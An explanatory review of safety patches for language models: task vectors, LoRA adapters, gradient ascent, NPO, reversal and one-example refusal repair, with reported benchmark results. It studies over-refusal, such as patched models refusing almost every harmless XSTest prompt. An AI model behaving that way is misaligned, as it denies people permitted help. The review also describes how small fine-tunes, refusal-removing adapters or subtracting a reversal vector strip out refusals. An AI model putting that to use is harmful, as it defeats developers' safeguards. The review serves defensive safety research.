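# Safety patches for language models: adding separately trained safety modules to existing weights, and the cost to general ability

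## What a safety patch is and how weights can be added

A safety patch is a small change to a language model's weights that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Developers train the patch separately, usually on a set of harmful prompts, and then add it to an existing model without retraining the whole model. The existing model is called the backbone, and its weights stay frozen during the patch's training. A patch can strengthen a model that already refuses most harmful requests, or restore refusals that a model lost in later training. Most published tests use open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

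### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of matrix multiplications. The weights are the entries of those matrices, and a "7B" model has about seven billion of them. Pretraining sets the weights by making the model predict the next word in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions and answers about medicine or code. Alignment is the part of this later training that teaches the model to behave as its developers intend, which includes refusing requests such as one for bomb-making instructions.

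Researchers usually measure refusal by the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{the judge rates the answer to } x \text{ as unsafe}\right]$$

where θ stands for all the model's weights, H is the set of harmful prompts and the judge is a second language model. Lower is safer. A model that refused everything would score a perfect zero, which is why a second number has to stand beside it. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, often because of one alarming word; the stock example, which Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) use in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, is a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process. *Deactivating Refusal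 Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to the training data. Harmful training prompts contain innocent turns of phrase as well as harmful ones, and safety training ties refusal to both. Utility, finally, means performance on ordinary tasks such as general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and conversation.

### Why harmless training erodes refusals

Fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's refusals, even when the training data is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two aligned models for a single pass over Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The increase was much larger when the training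 data was openly harmful. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten such examples, at a cost of less than 20 US cents, raised its share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

Guo and colleagues found that harmless data weakened safety much more. After full fine-tuning on only 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful instructions, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. They trained more aggressively, with five passes over the data, a higher learning rate and smaller batches, and Qi and colleagues had already found that high learning rates and small batches make the loss of safety worse. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell by almost 14 points, a loss few developers would accept. With LoRA, a gentler method explained below, the attack success rate was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that LoRA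 training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did.

Researchers still dispute why this happens. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model forgets its earlier alignment, or that training for helpfulness pulls against training for harmlessness. Others blamed a few outlying examples whose gradients (the directions in which training pushes the weights) conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested that idea by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples, so conflict worsens the damage but isn't necessary for it.

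Their explanation is that the internal signal for refusal survives, but the last layers stop turning it into a refusal. Copying the final layer's activations from the aligned model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the lost margin between refusing and complying. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the final layer's state almost determines the next word by construction. The recovery experiments are stronger evidence, since ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after the 100-example run, and fifty were enough after the 5,000-example run. If so little training can restore refusals, a small weight change may be able to do it too. However, the utility checks after recovery used MMLU, BoolQ and ARC-Easy, which don't test for over-refusal, so some of the restored caution may have been indiscriminate.

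### Task vectors

Training changes weights, and one can store the change and use it again. A task vector is the weights after some training minus the weights before it:

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{after}}-\theta_{\text{before}},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}+\lambda\,\tau$$

The number λ is the merging coefficient. Suppose a model consisted of one 2×2 matrix, and safety training changed it as follows:

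$$\begin{pmatrix}1.0&0.5\\0.3&0.8\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0.9\\0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tau=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.4\\-0.1&-0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Now take a sister model, which started from the same weights but went through different training. Adding the vector with a coefficient of 0.5 gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0.4\\0.3&0.9\end{pmatrix}+0.5\,\tau=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0.6\\0.25&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

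and subtracting it at full strength gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0.4\\0.3&0.9\end{pmatrix}-\tau=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.0\\0.4&1.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The sister model has moved towards or away from the effect of the safety training without further training. A safety patch in this form is called a safety vector.

The idea grew out of image classification. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) aimed to improve CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on tasks where it did badly, without harming it elsewhere. The method, which takes its name from software patching, fine-tunes the model on the weak task and then takes the weighted average (1 − α) × old + α × new of the old and new weights, with α chosen on held-out data. This equals old + α × (new − old), the rule above. On nine tasks, the largest CLIP model tested gained 15 to 60 percentage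 points, while losing less than one point on ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition. Patching worked better in larger models. Fine-tuning on each task separately and combining the results produced a worse model than training on all nine tasks together, an early sign that independent patches can interfere with each other.

Later in 2022, the same group moved from interpolating weights to adding vectors freely, a method it called task arithmetic. The group could add a vector to a model other than the one that produced it, add several vectors to one model, or use a negative coefficient. One experiment led directly to safety patches. The group fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, took the difference in weights, and subtracted it from the original model. The resulting model's output was much less toxic and nearly as fluent. The group also tried analogies of the form "A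 is to B as C is to D", using vectors from three tasks to improve performance on a fourth.

The toxicity result has not carried over cleanly to larger models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) repeated the subtraction on Llama-2-7B, and the plain vector did not reduce toxicity well without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The paper's proposed explanation is that fine-tuning on toxic text also teaches things that other kinds of fine-tuning teach, and subtraction removes those too. Removing the shared component from the vector before subtracting it gave a better result. A safety vector carries the same risk because it contains everything the training changed, including unwanted changes.

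### Why addition can work at all

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually gives a useless one, even if both are good at the same task. One reason is that the units inside a layer have no natural order. Shuffling them and adjusting the neighbouring matrices to match makes the weights look entirely different without changing what the network computes. Adding two unrelated networks entry by entry therefore mixes units that do unrelated things. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights avoid this problem because each unit keeps its position from pretraining, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*.

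Such models also tend to lie in the same basin of the loss, the quantity that training makes small. If the loss stays low all along the straight line between two models, they have what the literature calls linear mode connectivity. Song and Zheng give a bound for the midpoint of two trained models:

$$\mathcal{L}\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right)-\tfrac12\left(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\right)\le \frac{c}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

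Here c limits how sharply the loss can curve. The bound on the damage grows with the square of the distance the model has moved, so moving ten times as far makes the bound a hundred times larger.

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured how much each stage of training changed a model's weights, as a fraction of their overall size (the norm). Training on pairs of better and worse answers changed the weights of released models with 1 to 8 billion parameters by about 0.1% or less. Supervised fine-tuning changed Olmo-3-7B's weights by about 15%, and long stretches of its pretraining changed them by about 37%. Models fine-tuned from the same base can therefore end up at very different distances from it, and a vector that works well for one may work badly for another.

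A safety patch has to change the model's answers to harmful prompts and leave its other answers alone, which a low loss does not guarantee. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, a study of models that handle images and text, describes a property that would allow this, called weight disentanglement. In a model with this property, moving the weights in different directions changes separate parts of what the model computes. The study found that the property arises during pretraining and that task arithmetic depends on it.

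### LoRA adapters

A full task vector is as large as the model. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, makes the change much smaller by restricting its form:

$$W' = W + BA$$

W is a frozen weight matrix with n_out rows and n_in columns. B has n_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n_in columns, so together they hold r(n_in + n_out) numbers instead of n_in × n_out. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a width of 4,096 and a rank r of 8. At those sizes, a square matrix has 16,777,216 entries and its adapter has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* reports 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning. The vector τ in the 2×2 example happens to have rank 1, because it is the column (2, −1) times the row (0.1, 0.2).

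The product BA is a difference in weights, so it can be scaled and added like a task vector. The developer can merge it permanently by computing W + BA once and saving the result as an ordinary model, which runs as fast as the original. Alternatively, the developer can keep the adapter in its own file and have the computer calculate Wx + B(Ax) for each input x. Both methods give the same answers apart from rounding. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes adapters of this kind as plugins and reviews methods that mix several of them. A separate safety module needs a little extra computation, but an operator can update it or switch it on for some requests only. Anyone who runs the model can also leave it off. A merged patch is harder to leave off by accident, but it gives no protection against someone who has the weights and is willing to fine-tune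 them.

Patches are small, and many models store weights in a 16-bit format, so rounding can erase part of a patch. Any weight change smaller than half a rounding step disappears when the patch is added. When Shiromani repeated a released training stage of OLMo-2-1B and rounded the result to 16 bits, about 48% of the weights returned to their old values. The update's effect on the model's output, per unit of weight change, shifted by only 3%, so the lost changes hardly mattered in that case.

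### Rules for merging

When several vectors are added to one model, they can contain different changes to the same weight. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the common rules for combining these changes. The table applies four of the rules to a weight that changed by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2 in three fine-tuned copies of a model.

| Rule | What it does | Merged change |
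|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Takes the mean of the models' weights | +0.07 |
| Task arithmetic | Adds up the changes and multiplies by λ (here 0.5) | +0.10 |
| TIES | Sets the smallest changes in each model to zero, picks the sign with more total weight behind it, and averages only the changes with that sign (here all three survive the trimming) | +0.20 |
| Fisher merging | Takes a weighted mean, with more weight for models whose output is sensitive to this parameter (here 1, 1 and 8) | −0.12 |

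The sensitivity in the last row is the Fisher information, roughly the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities with respect to that weight. The four rules produce four different results, one with the opposite sign. None of the rules depends on which change produces the refusals.

### Drop and rescale

Another way to reduce collisions is to make each vector sparse before merging. Drop and rescale, or DARE, which Yu and colleagues introduced, sets a random share q of the changes to zero and divides the rest by 1 − q. With q = 0.5, the vector τ from the 2×2 example might become

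$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.8\\-0.2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Every single entry is now wrong, but the average over many random draws is right. A change Δ survives with probability 1 − q and then has the value Δ/(1 − q), so its expected value is

$$(1-q)\cdot\frac{\Delta}{1-q}+q\cdot 0=\Delta$$

and its variance is

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{1-q}-\Delta^2=\frac{q}{1-q}\,\Delta^2$$

At q = 0.9 the variance is 9Δ², so the typical error in one weight is three times the change itself. The method can still work because each output of a layer sums thousands of terms and the errors partly cancel. If 4,096 equal contributions all had the same sign, the error in their sum would be about 5%. Real contributions have mixed signs, which makes the relative error larger.

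Yu and colleagues removed 90% and sometimes 99% of the weight changes from fine-tuned models, including the WizardMath family of mathematics models, with little loss on the models' own tasks. Without rescaling, removing just 30 or 40% of the changes made results noticeably worse. Most of the changes in these models were smaller than 0.002. The method failed on models that had gone through further pretraining, where the changes reached about 0.03.

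Shiromani used a stricter test, comparing the full output probabilities of the thinned and unthinned models. Dropping 99% of a reinforcement-learning update to OLMo-2-1B produced an error equal to 22% of the update's effect. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, dropping only 90% produced an error of 53%. A model's benchmark score can evidently stay steady while its output probabilities shift a good deal, which matters for safety because a refusal can depend on the probability of the first few words.

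The meaning of p differs between papers. Yu and colleagues use p for the share of changes dropped and divide the surviving changes by 1 − p, as does *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024). Zhao and colleagues and Shiromani use p for the share kept and divide by p. Setting p = 0.3 therefore removes 30% of a patch under the first convention and 70% under the second.

### Hardening and repair

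Zhao and colleagues work on hardening. They start with an aligned model as its developer released it, including any remaining faults. For example, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 24% of the harmful prompts in their main test set, averaged over four jailbreak methods (ways of wording or padding a prompt to get past a model's refusals). It also refused 8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test for over-refusal. A hardening patch should lower both figures without changing utility. No earlier version of the model meets that goal, so none can serve as a target.

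Bhardwaj and colleagues repair aligned models that have lost refusals through later fine-tuning, for example on Chinese or code. Such a model has a safer ancestor, the aligned model before that fine-tuning. They fine-tune a copy of the ancestor on harmful questions and answers until it is unsafe, subtract the unsafe copy's weights from the ancestor's, and add the difference to the damaged model's weights. Task arithmetic calls this an analogy, in which the unsafe copy is to the aligned model as the damaged model is to the repaired one. A repair patch succeeds if refusals return to about their old level and the model keeps its new skill in Chinese or code.

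A safety patch meant for repair can make an undamaged model worse. Zhao and colleagues applied the repair method of Bhardwaj and colleagues to the undamaged Llama-2-7B-Chat, which moved its aligned weights even further from those of the unsafe copy. The attack success rate rose from 24% to almost 40%, and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 8% to 66%. An independent repetition would be useful, because Zhao and colleagues ran the method as a baseline for their own.

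## Three ways to train a patch from harmful prompts

Every recipe for a safety patch starts from a set of harmful prompts. The recipes differ in the answers that go with the prompts, and in whether training makes those answers more or less likely. All of them build on the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which is the negative log-probability of an answer y to a prompt x, added up over the answer's tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads and writes):

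$$\ell(x,y;\theta)=-\sum_{i}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

Ordinary training lowers this loss, which makes the answer more likely. Below, θ is the backbone's weights, y⁻ is a harmful answer, and y⁺ is a refusal.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent uses harmful prompts with harmful answers, but flips the sign of the loss, so that each training step makes the harmful answer less likely. The developer trains a copy of the backbone this way and subtracts the backbone from the result:

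$$L_{\mathrm{GA}}=-\frac{1}{|D_h|}\sum_{(x,y^-)\in D_h}\ell(x,y^-;\theta'),\qquad v=\theta_{\mathrm{GA}}-\theta$$

D_h is the harmful dataset, and θ′ denotes the weights of the copy during training. Zhao and colleagues fill D_h with 500 harmful questions for which jailbreaks had already worked on the model, but leave out the jailbreak wording.

The method became popular partly because the data is easy to get. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) points out that a developer can collect harmful answers from user reports or from deliberate attempts to provoke them, but often has to pay people to write good answers.

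The problem is that the loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Cutting a token's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the ascent loss by 4.6, and cutting it again to 0.0001% lowers it by another 4.6, though hardly any user would notice the second cut. The gradient that updates the weights doesn't fade either. For a token with probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to the token's raw score is 1 − p. This shrinks towards 0 in ordinary training, where p rises towards 1, but in gradient ascent p falls towards 0, so the derivative grows towards 1 and stays there.

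Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the outcome catastrophic collapse. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on facts about 200 invented authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. When they tried to make it forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent did best after six steps and then got drastically worse. They found no pattern that would let a developer predict when to stop.

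Fluency suffers because the loss only covers what the model should not write. Yao and colleagues applied gradient ascent to OPT-1.3B, a small pretrained model. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful answers had passed 60, yet the model still gave harmful replies, probably because a harmful question has many harmful answers and the dataset holds only a few. After about 1,000 batches, the sample replies to harmful prompts were only whitespace. The model also answered ordinary questions with nonsense, such as the word "Answer" over and over. Because they have no good answers to train on, Yao and colleagues accept nonsense in reply to harmful prompts, but not in reply to ordinary ones.

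The remedy adds two terms to the loss. One trains the model to answer harmful prompts with unrelated harmless text, so that it still writes sentences. The other penalises the difference between the original and new models' output probabilities on ordinary prompts, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This preserved performance better than training on good answers to ordinary prompts. The ordinary prompts also had to have the same format as the harmful ones, because otherwise the model could learn to tell them apart by format alone.

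Zhao and colleagues leave out the extra terms and instead stop training early. They train Llama-2-7B-Chat for 62 steps, or about four passes over the data, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 for 45.

Models already trained to refuse can fail in another way, by refusing harmless prompts too. When Zhao and colleagues ran Yao's method, including the KL term, on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, the model refused every harmless prompt in XSTest and in OKTest, a similar test for over-refusal. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded from 1 to 10, fell from 6.49 to 3.12. Ascent lowers the probability of harmful answers, so other responses must become more likely, and in an aligned model those are probably refusals.

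### Bounded losses

Zhang, Lin and colleagues propose negative preference optimization (NPO), which uses the same data as gradient ascent but compares the model with its own starting point:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_{\theta'}(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\theta}(y^-\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The ratio can't go below zero, so neither can the loss. The gradient is the gradient of ascent multiplied by a weight:

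$$w=\frac{2\,p_{\theta'}^{\,\beta}}{p_{\theta'}^{\,\beta}+p_{\theta}^{\,\beta}}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal and w is 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. If training then halves the probability of every token in a 100-token answer, the probability of the whole answer falls by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. With β = 0.1, the weight drops to about 0.002, so that answer has little further effect on training. A smaller β makes the weight fall more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

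The weights still drift under NPO, whose loss has a lower bound, but far more slowly than under gradient ascent. For a simple logistic classifier, Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and to the logarithm of that number under NPO. In tests on the invented authors, NPO combined with training on the facts to be kept was the only method that passed their test for forgetting 10% of the data while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Its answers also stayed readable, while gradient ascent often produced gibberish.

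Forgetting biographies is a different task from refusing harmful requests, and the results on safety are much less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues compared both losses on Llama-2-7B-Chat, each with a KL term on ordinary data:

| Model | Attack success rate, four jailbreaks | Refusals on XSTest | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 24% | 8% | 6.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 12.25% | 35.2% | 4.01 |
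| NPO | 30% | 18.8% | 5.62 |

NPO did less damage, but it didn't make the model any safer. In a harder test, Zhao and colleagues trained the model in three successive rounds, each with 1,000 examples of a new kind of harm. On average over the rounds, NPO cut harmful answers on the BeaverTails benchmark from about 25% to zero, but the model refused 99.47% of the harmless XSTest prompts. With gradient ascent, 3% of the BeaverTails answers were harmful and the model refused 27% of the XSTest prompts. The team ran both methods as baselines for a rival method of its own, and better tuning might have helped NPO. Still, the floor only limits how hard training pushes against harmful answers, and doesn't protect answers to harmless prompts that look alarming.

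### Reversal

Reversal trains towards the harmful answers and then turns the result around. As in the repair method of Bhardwaj and colleagues, the safety vector is the aligned model minus a copy that the ordinary loss has made unsafe:

$$L_{\mathrm{rev}}=\frac{1}{|D_h|}\sum_{(x,y^-)\in D_h}\ell(x,y^-;\theta'),\qquad v=\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{unsafe}}$$

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the unsafe copy on only 100 questions with unsafe answers. To collect them, they first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, which weakened its refusals, and had it answer the 550 questions in CatQA, a benchmark they had written. GPT-4 identified the unsafe answers, and the researchers sampled 100 of these with their questions. They also used CatQA as a safety test, so their results on other benchmarks are more reliable evidence. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses the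 same kind of negation as a baseline, called "naive task vector".

Reversal and gradient ascent are equivalent for the first small training step. After one step of ordinary training at learning rate η, the unsafe copy has the weights θ − η∇ℓ. Subtracting these from the aligned model's weights θ gives +η∇ℓ, which is exactly one step of ascent. The methods differ as training continues. Ascent keeps making the harmful answers less likely, and its updates don't shrink. Training the unsafe copy makes those answers more likely, so its loss approaches its minimum of zero and training slows down. Reversal therefore avoids runaway training, but the developer never trains the final model. Adding v moves the weights beyond the aligned model, along the line that starts at the unsafe copy, and only testing can show how far along that line the model still works.

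A simpler vector would be the aligned model's weights minus the weights it had before alignment (the base model). Bhardwaj and colleagues reject this because common alignment methods train helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the difference contains both. Adding it to a model derived from the aligned one would apply the helpfulness training a second time.

Reversal avoids this only if harmful training removed the unsafe copy's safety and changed nothing else. Harmful training changes the weights by −s + e, where s is the safety that the copy lost and e is everything else it picked up, such as the length and style of the harmful answers. Reversing this change gives a safety vector of s − e. If the harmful answers were unusually short, the vector would push the patched model towards longer ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that e is small, based on earlier work by two of them.

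An experiment by Zhao and colleagues partly tests this assumption. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on their 500 harmful examples with the ordinary loss and added the resulting change to the backbone without reversing it. The attack success rate rose from 24% to 81%, while the average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell only from 40.35 to 39.28, and MT-Bench from 6.01 to 5.76. The change therefore mostly affected safety, as the assumption requires. However, refusals of harmless XSTest prompts also fell, from 8% to zero. Harmful training had removed the model's excess caution along with its justified caution, so a reversed vector should add both. This fits the sharp rise in over-refusal that Zhao and colleagues saw when they applied a reversal vector to an undamaged model.

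### Refusal training

The most direct recipe trains the model on the behaviour that the developer wants. The data pairs harmful prompts with refusals, usually mixed with harmless prompts and helpful answers:

$$L_{\mathrm{ref}}=\sum_{(x,y^+)\in D_S}\ell(x,y^+;\theta')+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_B}\ell(x,y;\theta'),\qquad v=\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\theta$$

D_S holds the refusals and D_B the harmless examples. A trained LoRA adapter is already the weight difference v. This loss cannot go below zero, and its targets are fluent sentences, so there is no reason to expect the model to produce whitespace or gibberish.

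If every training example ends in a refusal, a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything, without learning to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on refusals alone made the model collapse into refusing everything, so it balances 5,000 harmful prompts with 5,000 harmless ones from Alpaca. Alpaca's prompts are mostly everyday instructions, which teach the model to keep answering ordinary requests but may do little to stop it refusing harmless requests that contain an alarming word.

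Their set-up is the same as plain refusal training, except that a second adapter makes the backbone comply with harmful requests while they train the refusal adapter. This gives the refusal adapter something to correct. An aligned model already refuses most of the prompts, so there would be little to learn from them.

Not everyone agrees that the mix needs harmless examples. The best evidence that it doesn't comes from an experiment that used only one refusal and no harmless examples.

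### Recovery from a single example

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, restored refusals in fine-tuned models by training the models on a single harmful question paired with a refusal. They trained the damaged model directly rather than training a separate module on a frozen backbone and adding it afterwards. The main experiment therefore shows how little data a repair can need, but gives only indirect evidence of how a reusable patch would perform.

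They chose the example from 256 harmful instructions, for which Llama-2-7B-Chat had written the refusals. The search looks for a selection w that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{harm}}}\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p_{\theta(w)}\right)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{task}}}\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\theta^*}\,\|\,p_{\theta(w)}\right)$$

plus a small regularising term. Here θ₀ is the original aligned model, θ* the damaged one, and θ(w) the damaged one after training on the selected example. The repaired model should thus behave like the aligned model on harmful prompts and like the fine-tuned model on its new task. The winning example was a question about bypassing system security checks, with a two-sentence refusal. Zhang, He and colleagues then trained each damaged model on it for ten passes.

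The table gives the attack success rates on the 330 prompts of HEx-PHI for models that they had first fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one-example repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Damaging the models with 1,000 harmful examples hardly changed the outcome. The repair worked even when the harmful data included the same security question with a harmful answer. When the damaging data mixed harmful examples with GSM8K, the models kept their gains in mathematics, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 points. Zhang, He and colleagues used ten examples for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten. Fine-tuning on database queries had left the model with an attack success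 rate of 12.4%. The repair reduced it to zero and barely changed the MMLU score.

The patch's effectiveness depended on the choice of example. On a damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat, general refusals reduced the attack success rate from 95.2% to between 0 and 0.3%, but a refusal to write malware reduced it only to 16.4%. Zhang, He and colleagues attribute the general examples' success to their gradients, which point in much the same directions as the average gradient over all 256 refusals. These results, like the ten-example recoveries of Guo and colleagues, suggest that harmful fine-tuning leaves most of the model's refusal mechanism in place.

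Zhang, He and colleagues ran no benchmark for over-refusal, although all three open models ended up refusing more than they did before the damage. Their utility tests cover database queries, school mathematics, dialogue summaries, general knowledge and conversation, where alarming words are rare. Two of their side experiments give cause for concern. In one, adding more refusals brought little extra safety and noticeably reduced accuracy on database queries. In the other, which is much closer to a patch, they added the strongest components of the single example's gradient to the weights with an adjustable coefficient. On Llama-2-7B-Chat this worked at coefficients between about 1.0 and 1.2. Above 1.2, the model began to refuse harmless requests and its task score dropped quickly.

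The conflict with Ham and colleagues' findings may therefore come from the amount of training. Ten passes over one refusal change the weights only a little, while a long run on thousands of refusals can teach the model to always refuse. A developer who trains a patch of any strength should include harmless examples, preferably some that sound dangerous.

### Data, cost and unsafe by-products

All of these recipes are cheap next to full alignment training, and they differ more in the material that the developer has to handle.

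| Recipe | Data | Training | Unsafe material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (Zhao and colleagues) | 500 harmful prompts with harmful answers | 62 steps of 32 examples on Llama-2-7B-Chat | The harmful answers |
| Reversal (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | 100 harmful prompts with harmful answers | Two fine-tuning runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of them to obtain the harmful answers | The harmful answers and an unsafe model |
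| Refusal training (Ham and colleagues) | 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones | 30 minutes on an A100 graphics processor for both adapters, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The harmful answers and an adapter that removes refusals |
| One-example repair (Zhang, He and colleagues) | One harmful prompt with a refusal | One to two minutes of processor time on Llama-2-7B-Chat | None for the training itself |

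Refusal training may not need large datasets either. With the refusal adapter of Ham and colleagues, 9.6% of answers on BeaverTails were harmful after training on 100 examples, and 4.3% after 5,000. The adapter that removes refusals needed more data, with harmful answers rising from 23.8% after 100 examples to 84.1% after 500. Adding a KL term to gradient ascent increases memory use, because the original model has to stay loaded alongside the one being trained.

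Ham and colleagues warn that the provider must keep the refusal-removing adapter under strict control. Plain refusal training avoids this problem because it needs neither harmful answers nor an unsafe model. With reversal, deleting the unsafe copy isn't enough. The vector is θ − θ_unsafe, so anyone who has the aligned model and the full vector can subtract the vector from the model to recover the unsafe copy. For an open model this adds little danger, because 100 harmful examples are enough to remove the refusals anyway. For a model with secret weights, the developer should guard a reversal vector as carefully as the unsafe model.

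## Adding one safety vector to a fine-tuned model

Bhardwaj and colleagues introduced their repair method, RESTA ("restoring safety through task arithmetic"), in 2024. A developer makes one safety vector by reversal and adds it to any model fine-tuned from the same aligned model. The team tested RESTA only on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. Many later methods refine RESTA or use it as a baseline.

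### What the arithmetic assumes

Let θ be the weights of the aligned model and v the safety vector. Bhardwaj and colleagues split the weights of a fine-tuned model into three parts:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}=\theta+t-\kappa v$$

Here t is the change that the new task needed, and κ is the amount of safety that fine-tuning removed, measured in units of v. If κ is 1, fine-tuning did as much damage along v as the deliberate training of the unsafe copy. The repair adds the vector back with a merging coefficient γ:

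$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}}=\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}+\gamma v=\theta+t-(\kappa-\gamma)v$$

If γ is smaller than κ, some of the damage remains. With κ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the model is still 0.3v short of where it should be. If γ equals κ, the damage cancels and only the task change is left. If γ is larger than κ, the weights move past the aligned model, away from the unsafe copy, into a region where nobody has trained a model.

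An undamaged model has κ = 0, so any positive γ overshoots. Zhao and colleagues tested this case, and the model became both less safe and too cautious. In the equation, safety grows steadily along v, but this evidently stops being true past some point.

A developer doesn't know κ and can't find it from the equation, which holds for any κ if t = θ_ft − θ + κv. The method relies on the assumption that for some κ, the remaining change t contains the new skill and no loss of safety. Only tests of the repaired model can support this assumption.

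One could try to estimate κ by measuring how far fine-tuning moved the weights against v:

$$\hat\kappa=-\frac{\langle\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}-\theta,\,v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^2}=\kappa-\frac{\langle t,v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

The estimate is correct only if t is perpendicular to v, meaning that learning the task required no movement along the safety vector. Bhardwaj and colleagues use γ = 0.5 for every model instead of estimating κ, because this value worked stably across their tasks.

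### Ten damaged models

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five datasets, once with LoRA and once by updating all the weights, which gave them ten damaged models. Three of the datasets were versions of Alpaca in Chinese, Hindi and English. The other two covered code and school mathematics. The Chinese and Hindi sets had about 50,000 examples each, and the researchers mixed in another 50,000 in English so that the models would still follow English instructions.

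Bhardwaj and colleagues used one safety vector for the LoRA models and another for the fully fine-tuned models. They used the same two vectors for all five datasets and all the safety tests.

The researchers used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was unsafe, and left out answers when its content filter blocked the grading. If the filter mostly blocked the worst answers, the true shares of unsafe answers are higher than the published ones.

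### How much safety came back

The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers before and after the repair. The first four rows are averages over the five datasets. The last two cover only the models trained on Chinese and English Alpaca.

| Test set | Undamaged model | LoRA models | Fully fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA (550 questions) | 2.18 | 33.57 → 13.22 | 22.16 → 4.68 |
| HarmfulQA (196) | 1.53 | 18.21 → 5.85 | 10.60 → 1.54 |
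| AdversarialQA (200) | 1.51 | 29.74 → 10.28 | 16.49 → 3.57 |
| DangerousQA (200) | 1.51 | 7.83 → 2.46 | 5.69 → 0.75 |
| CatQA in Vietnamese | 10.20 | 53.59 → 27.39 | 45.46 → 24.09 |
| CatQA in Chinese | 15.32 | 55.13 → 37.78 | 51.93 → 27.39 |

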